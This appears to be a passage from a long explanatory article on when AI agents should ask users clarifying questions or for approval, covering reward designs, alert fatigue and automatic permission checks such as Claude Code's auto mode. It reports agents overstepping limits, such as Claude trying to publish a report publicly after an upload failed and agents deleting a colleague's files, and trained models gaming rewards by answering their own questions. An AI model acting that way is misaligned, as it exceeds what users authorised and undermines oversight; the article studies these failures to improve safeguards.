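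These gains start from a low base. Across the five models, the agents were right on average about whether to ask in 68 percent of the household tasks and 49 percent of the shopping tasks, where guessing at random would have been right about half the time. GPT-5.1 asked about 48 percent of the incomplete household requests but only 10.5 percent of the incomplete shopping requests. This is probably because "put a mug somewhere" is obviously unfinished, while a request for a shirt under $50 seems complete even if the user has a colour in mind.

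The same rating also meant different things for different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's share of correct decisions on household tasks rose from 64 to 86 percent, while GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking. Across all the tests, agents completed 27.0 percent of tasks with the second number and 27.8 percent without it. The difference may be due to chance, but Matsnev found runs in which the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and hardly at all about what to do.

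### Trying out several readings

Instead of requesting a number, a designer can have the agent write out several readings of a request, work out what it would do under each, and compare the results. Information theory gives a way to separate two sources of disagreement:

H(action) = I(action; reading) + average H(action | reading)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit. I is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which reading is right, and the last term is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew.

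Suppose the traveller is equally likely to be thrifty or hurried. If the agent always picks the cheap flight for a thrifty traveller and the direct one for a hurried traveller, the one bit of uncertainty in its choice comes entirely from doubt about intent, and one answer from the user removes it. If the agent picks between the flights at random for either traveller, that bit comes entirely from its own unreliability, and an answer would not help. A designer who only ran the agent repeatedly on the original request would see the same even split in both cases.

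A programming method called ClarifyGPT has this problem. It writes several programs from one request and asks a question when they behave differently, even if the difference is due to a bug. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, avoid much of this by fixing the answer to a question before they compare programs. Suppose a user asks for a function that lists the three players with the highest scores, best first. CONTRA would handle it roughly as follows:

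1. The model lists possible questions, with two plausible answers to each. It might ask which sorting method to use, what order to list the players in, whether scores can be decimals, and what to do about a tie for third place.
2. It drops questions that don't affect what the program must do, such as the sorting method.
3. It drops questions that the request already answers, and it has to quote the words that answer them. "Best first" settles the order.
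4. For each question left, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree, so a single bug is less likely to matter.
5. It keeps a question only if the two answers lead to different outputs on some input. The programs for whole numbers and decimals list the same players, so it drops that question. With scores of 10, 9, 8 and 8, one answer about ties gives three names and the other gives four.
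6. It asks about the tie. If other questions had survived, it would check after each reply whether they still needed asking.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. They compared the questions asked with a list of the questions each task required.

| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of needed questions it asked |
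|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures, but it still missed most of the questions it needed to ask, and it had to write six programs for every question it tested. An assistant booking travel can't buy both tickets to see what happens, but it can compare the plans it would make for a traveller who wants to save money and one who wants to save time. If the plans differ, the user's answer would change what the assistant does, though that doesn't show that the change is worth interrupting the user for.

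### Choosing the most informative question

If several questions remain, the agent can pick the one with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in its uncertainty about what the user wants:

expected gain = H(intent) − Σ P(answer) × H(intent | answer)

With a 60 percent chance that the traveller is thrifty, the agent has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A truthful answer to a clear question removes all of it. If the question is so vague that one reply in five suggests the wrong preference, the answer removes only 0.27 bits on average.

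But the formula leaves out how much each answer matters. If the traveller is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, asking about the seat gains a full bit, slightly more than asking about the flight. An agent that used only information gain would ask about the seat first, even though the wrong flight would do far more harm. Ranking questions by the value of asking avoids this mistake because that measure includes the harm.

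An agent also can't calculate the gain exactly when users may want almost anything and reply in any words. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, therefore trained a small model to ask informative questions. During training they knew the user's real goal, so they could reward each question by how much more probable the exchange made that goal:

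reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ length of the goal

The model received a reward of zero if it did not ask. The researchers trained it on retail customer service, then used it as a helper that could question the customer while another agent did the work.

| Helper | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average number of questions |
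|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of each question | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The two trained helpers did equally well in retail, but only the one trained on information gain also helped with airline tasks, which it had not seen in training. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between the two was about five tasks per run.

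### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave the different doubts to different agents. One agent edited the code while another read the record of its work and looked for missing information. They were tested on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, with details missing from the descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that could also ask questions.

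*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about this research, reports that agents unable to ask questions solved 54.8 percent, while agents with the full descriptions solved 70.4 percent. The pair's questions therefore closed nearly all of the gap caused by the missing details.

The pair asked questions on 69 percent of the tasks, about three per task. The agent that could not ask solved 78 percent of the tasks where the pair didn't ask, which implies that it solved only about 44 percent of the tasks where the pair did ask. The pair solved 66 percent of the tasks where it asked, so it seems to have asked mostly where it needed help. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked nearly nine questions each time on 87 percent of the tasks, but solved the same share overall.

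Other tests had much less encouraging results. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, which included some complete requests, Edwards and Schuster's approach asked only 24 percent of the needed questions, and two-thirds of the questions it asked were unnecessary. Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, found that agents with full information solved 80 to 90 percent of its problems within three attempts. Agents with partial information and a way to ask a person solved about 30 percent at best. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had earlier found in *Ambig-SWE* that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, although their results improved by up to 74 percent when they interacted with the user.

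### Training a model to ask or answer

Developers can also train a model to decide when to pause. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous scenarios and reinforces pausing instead of making an assumption. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This fits the aim of the training but doesn't show that the training caused it, since complex tasks also leave more unspecified.

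Training a model to copy people's questions may work less well, because people and models are unsure about different things. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) studied a game in which one player recreates a picture from another's instructions. It found that the moments when human players asked questions were probably not the best guide to when a model should ask.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Their test, AskBench, takes ordinary exam questions and either removes details or adds false claims. For instance, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A second model plays the user and checks each question against a list of the missing details. These are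 the rewards used in training:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Gives a correct answer on the final turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2 |

Zhao and colleagues report that models trained this way gave more accurate answers and asked better questions, including in subjects outside the training data.

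Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested what a model learns from each part of a reward. They used questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as one that asks for an amount without specifying 2018 or 2019. Instructions alone had worked badly. A model told to decide for itself whether to ask for clarification did so on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones.

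The researchers then combined a reward for correct answers with two others. One measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that another model gave to the correct answer. The other gave 0.3 for asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and −0.3 for failing to ask when it was ambiguous or for asking when it was clear.

| Rewards used in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
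|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Correct answers and useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Correct answers and right decision to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

A model rewarded only for correct answers mostly learned to guess. It had never asked questions before this training, so it seldom produced one that could earn a reward.

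The reward favours asking whenever p, the probability that a question is ambiguous, is above one-third, because asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p. Only about 16 percent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the bottom row, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones in every hundred. The same method produced a more selective agent from a different model, which asked for clarification on 81 percent of the ambiguous questions and only 3 percent of the clear ones.

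### What a badly set reward would teach

A model can learn bad habits from the simulated user as well as from the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any question, the model can earn high rewards for generic questions. Their simulated user therefore gave details only when a question was specific and relevant. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem with a weaker simulated user, whose replies matched the real intent in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with it asked about only 46 percent of the ambiguous questions, presumably because asking had rarely helped.

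Letting a model grade its own questions also did harm. When Li and colleagues had the model in training judge how useful each reply was, it sought clarification on 23 percent of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for deciding to ask, the model's questions failed about twice as often. In many of these failures, the model wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself instead of waiting for the user.

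AskBench's rewards could have side effects. Every training question has something missing or false in it, and answering early loses 2 points while even a pointless question loses only 0.8. These rewards alone would give a model no incentive to answer a clear request straight away. If a developer added up the rewards from each turn, the model would also earn more by spreading its questions over several turns. Asking about four missing details one at a time would earn 3.2 points, while asking about all four in one message would earn 1, because the rewards include no penalty for taking up the user's time.

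## What repeated requests do to the user

The calculations so far have given each question a fixed penalty and assumed that the user answers the fortieth as carefully as the first. But as requests multiply, each one costs the user more and the answer is worth less. Approval requests show this most clearly. If the agent would otherwise go ahead, and the user never blocks a good action, then:

value of asking for approval = P(action is harmful) × harm × P(user stops it)

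When the agent wanted to move the traveller to an earlier flight home, the change had a 30 percent chance of leaving them 10 points worse off. The request is worth 3 points if the traveller catches every bad change, about half a point if they catch 17 percent, and 0.15 points if they catch 5 percent. The 17 and 5 percent figures come from an experiment on people using Claude Code.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

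Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the program's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent the company gave in March. Most of the commands are routine and deserve approval, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of single actions, so they are willing to say no. The comparison is rough, because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting it may only be a request for changes.

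The experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. A second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

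| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review whatever the check allowed would have added little, since the testers stopped only 6 of those 116 commands.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed about the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

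If the prompts did cause the fall, they made the user's veto less valuable, an effect that an agent will miss if it weighs each question separately. Suppose an agent proposes something that would lose the user 1,000 points. At the testers' rates, the user's veto saves an average of 170 points early in the session but only 50 after the fiftieth prompt. The 50 harmless requests have reduced the veto's value by 120 points, or 2.4 points each, even if answering them took no time.

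The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Anthropic was also studying its own product, which it wanted to make the default. For these reasons, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would stop a dangerous command. Still, the true figure would have to be more than six times as high to match the check.

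Programmers describe their own behavior more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

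Many users avoid the requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval of every action played a part in 80 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Even an alert user can't make a good decision from such a prompt, so fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval.

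*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how repeated requests affect safety. It compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and the second does worse because the reviewer tires. In the model, the safest policy refers fewer actions than it could. This result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, because the paper did not study real reviewers.

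### Warnings that doctors override

Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the alert. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of this research, describes a study in two university hospitals where doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93 percent. In another study, at two large academic medical centres, the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013.

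Doctors are often right to override an alert, for example when the patient has taken the drug safely for years. But doctors who dismiss alerts by habit can miss one that warns of a real danger, and researchers have linked some overrides to serious harm and death.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alert over time. The researchers examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

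The evidence favoured overload. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The study was observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for how ill their patients were.

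Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation, as acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, for alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The evidence that acceptance falls with time alone is therefore mixed, but the evidence against sending people many uninformative alerts is stronger. A designer who wants users to read approval requests should probably start by removing the repeated and pointless ones.

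A doctor who overrides an alert chose the drug, knows the patient and usually has a reason for going ahead, while a user who approves an agent's action didn't choose the command and may not understand it. Doctors who override 90 percent of alerts may therefore make sound decisions more often than users who approve 90 percent of an agent's requests, unless the agent's proposals are very reliable.

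### What an interruption takes

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. People who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on the requests, while those who saw only the 10 requests that an automatic reviewer passed on spent 120 seconds. The other eight requests therefore took less than three seconds each on average, probably because the task obviously required those actions.

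Those seconds exclude much of the burden of an interruption, because Yan's participants had no other work to do. A real user has to stop what they are doing and then find their place again. Ancker and colleagues cite research on alarms suggesting that frequent false alarms can make people worse at their task.

The agent also sits idle until the user answers, like the overnight programming job that stopped to ask about a file name. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about companies that use the check, reports that across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with the check as it did under the previous default. Anthropic adds that users of the check at companies that adopted it submit about 25 percent more code changes. Some of that difference may be because more productive programmers switched sooner.

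Fewer requests did not make Yan's participants stricter, however. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who saw all 18 requests approved 40 percent of these excessive actions, and people who saw only 10 approved 46 percent. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. These are some of the approval rates among people who saw every request:

| Action that nobody had asked for | Approved |
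|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Many of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because in this experiment, unlike Anthropic's, approving an excessive action could express a real preference. Someone might be glad of a phone call to the airport that they hadn't thought to request. The large differences in approval between actions also suggest that people were reading the requests.

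### A program that approves in the user's place

The automatic check that Anthropic compared with its testers is part of a setting called auto mode. In outline, it works like this:

1. Some actions run without review, such as reading files or editing those inside the project. Users can also allow particular commands themselves.
2. A separate model reviews the rest. It sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict.
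3. The model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again with more reasoning.
4. If the check still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason. It then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The second review prevents many needless interruptions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by its own staff, Anthropic found that the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 percent for the whole process. But the whole process missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far.

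Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used the check. A model rated how harmful each session was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A rating of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting records from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the check.

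Those percentages don't measure how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use, because they cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. If the systems flagged sessions with the check three times as often as sessions with manual approval, serious harm would be slightly more common with the check, at a ratio of 7.2 to 6.3. Users also chose the setting themselves at that time and may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work.

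Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the check independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks. The check missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of how well it resists malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

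Automatic checks have continued to spread despite this. Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that the check would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The August data all come from Claude Code, so they provide little evidence of how well the check handles a user's calendar or email.

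Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, has also made an automatic check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of conversations are interrupted at least once. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

### What a check cannot supply

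Another program can judge whether an agent's action is dangerous, but it can't supply the user's preference. Both of the Lisbon flights, for example, are safe to book. A program reviewing the purchase can confirm that the airline is genuine, the price is within budget and the user asked for a flight. It will approve whichever flight the agent picked, even if the user would have chosen the other.

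In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The check blocked the attempt as dangerous and asked the user what to do next, because where the report should go was the user's decision.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the record of earlier versions.

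Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much permission checks depend on what users leave unsaid. They ran three programming agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, on tasks including those from AmPermBench. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments without saying whose files it could delete. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the permission check approved the deletion.

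The agents proposed 143 actions that went too far, and 132 of them broke only limits that were not stated in the request or in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests, such as "only files that belong to this user", and reran each product's check on the same actions.

| Product | Excessive actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
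|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, but using a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code approved fewer excessive actions with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give verdicts and the software treats a missing verdict as a block. When the researchers gave the agents the limits at the start, the agents proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs.

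Yang and colleagues took the limits from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves or answer questions about them, and the study didn't measure how many questions that would take. A cautious default, such as leaving other people's files alone, could also make some questions unnecessary.

Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that a check will enforce it. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them. For 15 of those, its explanation mentioned something like the action's small scale or that it could be undone. The check had treated low risk as a substitute for permission, the mistake Milco objected to in Claude Code's instructions.

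An assistant can ask for approval less often without taking real choices away from the user. Suppose booking a trip to Lisbon involves 40 requests to open web pages, read the calendar and fill in forms, and one question about which flight to book. If an automatic check handles the 40 requests, the traveller still makes the only choice that depends on their preferences, and probably has more attention to give it.

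Designers can easily lose that benefit by discouraging both kinds of interruption at once. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a guide for Claude Code users, explains that auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it doing so. This makes sense for a job that runs overnight, but it could stop an assistant from asking about a layover, the only question worth asking, when the traveller is at their desk and cares about the answer.

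Some users already decide which actions need their approval based on preference as well as danger. One manager in Vorwerck's article set the check never to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf when he is communicating with someone. Even a safe message to a colleague may not say what he wants to say.

People also seem to want to make such choices case by case. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". But when the requests came, they still approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

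Salerno and colleagues warn designers against inferring users' preferences from their approvals in order to ask even less, because repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline. If a traveller has approved twenty connecting flights in a row, an agent could wrongly infer that they don't mind layovers, when they had stopped reading after the third.

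## Putting the question: wording, timing and silence

Suppose an automatic check now handles routine approvals, and the agent has one question left for the traveller, about the two flights to Lisbon. The traveller may still give a poor answer, or none, if the agent words the question badly or sends it at the wrong moment. If no answer comes, the agent still has to do something, even if it only waits.

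### Wording the choice

An agent that asks only "Which flight would you like?" leaves the traveller to repeat a comparison the agent has already made. It could instead write: "Two flights fit your dates. One is direct and costs $500, and the other costs $320 but has a stop that adds four hours. Neither is refundable, so I'll book nothing until you answer, but the cheaper fare may sell out tonight. Which would you like?"

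This version states the trade-off, so the traveller only has to decide whether four hours are worth $180, or $45 an hour, without opening either booking page. Students in Dhar's study postponed less after putting prices on individual features, and stating a trade-off as a price may help in the same way.

The message also leaves out the $540 flight with two stops, a clearly worse option that would only give the traveller more to read. But the agent can safely drop an option only if it knows what the traveller cares about. If the $540 flight has wider seats and the traveller has a bad back, it may be the best of the three.

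A list of options needs room for an answer that is not on it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build on its programming agent Codex, describes a tool that asks the user one to three short questions, each with an optional free-form reply. *Feat*, Rao's note introducing the tool, instructs the model to prefer one question unless several independent decisions are holding up the work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, an independent blogger's account of a test version (Vaughan, 2026), reports that the choices appear as a numbered list with an editable "Other" line. The program also refuses an answer while part of the list is off the screen.

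If ten flights each have some advantage, a full list may be too much for a traveller with no settled preference. The agent can show the two or three that differ most and mention that there are others.

Users disagree about the format of questions. In *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a Codex user wants a separate box for them, because people scroll past a question in the chat and answer it with "a vague half-sentence". Claude Code has a question tool of this kind, built by an engineer named Thariq. In replies to one of his Hacker News posts, one user asks Claude to use the tool instead of plain text, another finds the list of options the most annoying thing in the program, and a third complains that Claude asked about a response it had never displayed. A question should make sense on its own, since a user running several agents may see only the question.

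The agent ends its message about the flights by telling the traveller what will happen if they don't reply. Otherwise, someone who puts the message aside until morning might assume the agent will book something sensible in the meantime.

### Recommending an option

The agent could add, "I'd take the $320 flight." A traveller who doesn't much care can then agree and move on, and one who is stuck has a reason to pick one. But the traveller may also agree because the agent said so.

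This effect can be strong. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment, experts went along with an agent's randomly assigned choice on 86 percent of decisions. If their decisions would otherwise have split evenly between the two options, the agent changed at least 36 of every 50 that would have gone the other way, or 72 percent.

Suppose recommending the cheap flight had the same effect on hurried travellers. Asking was worth 20 points when a wrong booking was final and the traveller answered correctly. If 72 percent of hurried travellers now accept the cheap flight, which was already the agent's guess, the value of asking falls to 20 × (1 − 0.72) = 5.6 points.

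That figure is probably too high for flights. The experts were choosing between methods, and many may have thought either would do, whereas a traveller who hates layovers will say so. The figure may be more accurate for travellers with no settled preference, who benefit most from a recommendation but are also the least likely to notice that it has influenced them.

An agent can reduce the problem by separating what it knows from what it is guessing. If the connection leaves only 35 minutes to change planes, the traveller needs to know, and that may settle the choice. "I'd take the cheaper one" adds no such information unless the agent has learned something about this traveller. A conditional suggestion, such as "The $320 flight makes sense unless you need that afternoon", probably steers the traveller less than a flat one because they can see when to disagree. If the traveller asks what the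 agent would do, the agent should answer.

Order and highlighting can work as recommendations too. When a program displays a list with the first option already selected, a user in a hurry can accept it with one key. An agent with no view on which flight is better should avoid implying that it has one.

### One answer for many trips

Some questions are worth asking only if the agent can reuse the answer. An answer was worth 1.6 points for the pair of flights that suited either kind of traveller almost equally well, too little to justify asking, which loses 5 points. But if the answer settles four similar trips, it is worth 6.4 points, and the agent should ask.

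To get an answer that also covers future bookings, the agent can ask a broader question, such as "Shall I always book the direct flight when it costs less than $45 for each hour it saves?" It has to ask explicitly rather than infer this rule from one booking, because someone who picks the direct flight once may have been tired that week.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested a more ambitious idea, that an agent should ask about preferences its current task doesn't need but a later one will. They created 20 fictional users with 284 standing preferences between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The test had two stages:

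1. The agent worked through an average of 28 everyday tasks for each user. The simulated user never volunteered a preference but stated it if the agent asked about it.
2. The user then went offline, and the agent faced one new task for each preference. An assistant that didn't know the preference would tend to do the wrong thing, such as accepting an invitation to a crowded event.

A program checked whether the agent's first relevant decision respected the preference. These are the ranges across eight models:

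| What the agent had | Later tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|
| No guidance about asking | 15.0–23.7% |
| General advice that it could ask about lasting preferences | 13.3–32.0% |
| An instruction to ask one such question per task | 18.2–32.1% |
| The relevant preference itself | 82.5–96.7% |

The agents could nearly always act on a preference they were given, so their difficulty was in discovering preferences. With general advice, most hardly asked. With the instruction, seven of the eight asked roughly one question per task, but only 6 to 10 percent of those questions revealed a preference that mattered later. That comes to about 28 questions per user to learn roughly two of 14 preferences.

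The test was somewhat harsh. The simulated user dismissed any question that didn't match the hidden list, so a sensible question about something else counted as a miss. Wu and colleagues also chose preferences that a helpful assistant would not expect. Even so, few people would put up with 28 speculative questions for two useful answers.

An agent can avoid most of this guesswork by waiting until a choice comes up and then asking a broader question, because the current task shows which preference matters. The traveller can compare two real flights, and the answer settles both today's booking and the next one. The experiment didn't cover such questions, since it was limited to questions that the current task didn't require. An agent that waits still won't know the user's preference if the choice first comes up while the user is offline.

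### How soon the answer has to arrive

An agent that needs an answer for its current task has to decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how much the timing matters. It used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something, such as the goal (what the user wants produced), an input (which data to use) or a constraint (a rule to follow). A message from the user supplied the missing detail partway through the task, for instance that the file should be in a different format, and the agents could not ask for it themselves.

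The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the steps that the same model needed with full instructions. Other runs had full instructions from the start or never got the missing detail. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tasks using online tools and for software repairs.

| When the detail arrived | Goal, online tools | Input, online tools | Goal, repairs | Input, repairs |
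|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the online tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30 percent of the way through. When an input was missing instead, performance fell more gradually with delay, perhaps because an agent can work out some of the input by exploring. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little visible difference.

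The paper's figures for repairs contradict its abstract, which concludes that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Even at 90 percent, the missing goal, input or constraint still helped. The figures for online tasks support the conclusion only weakly, because the gap between 25 and 33 percent is about two cases out of 28. The repair figures also make late answers look better than they are, because some tasks needed only one step and the "late" message arrived immediately. Agents that received the missing input early did better than those with full instructions, which must be partly chance.

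The safer conclusion is that an early answer usually helps more, especially when the agent doesn't know what it is supposed to produce. Delay also wasted work. In the office tasks, when the answer came later, the agent had already taken more actions that a fully instructed agent would not have taken. Their share of the actions before the answer rose from zero to 22 percent.

The paper explains the pattern with a simple limit:

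value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information, assuming the agent can't undo them. Suppose the traveller has registered for two conferences in May and the agent doesn't know which one the request refers to. Every search depends on the answer, so C rises at once and the agent should ask before doing anything else. If the agent doesn't know which of two saved cards to use, C stays at zero until the agent reaches the payment page.

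The best time to ask the traveller to choose between the flights is after the agent knows the options and before it takes a step that depends on the answer and is hard to undo. Asking before the searches would gain nothing, because the traveller can't say whether a direct flight is worth the extra money until they know how much more it costs. Counting actions would be a misleading way to time the question, since the agent can run thirty searches without committing the traveller to anything, but one non-refundable purchase can make the answer useless.

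Given the option to ask questions, the agents in the study judged the timing poorly. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is late to be finding out the goal. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

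Claude succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, even though Claude asked fewer questions and asked them later. The difference probably has more to do with how well each model did the rest of the work than with the quality of its questions. The paper suggests question quality as a possible explanation, but it also describes GPT-5.2's questions as more specific, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter.

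### Before the work, with a plan, midway or at the end

A designer can build these findings into the points at which an agent normally consults its user.

| When the agent asks | Lisbon example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Which of the two conferences? | The agent doesn't know the fares yet |
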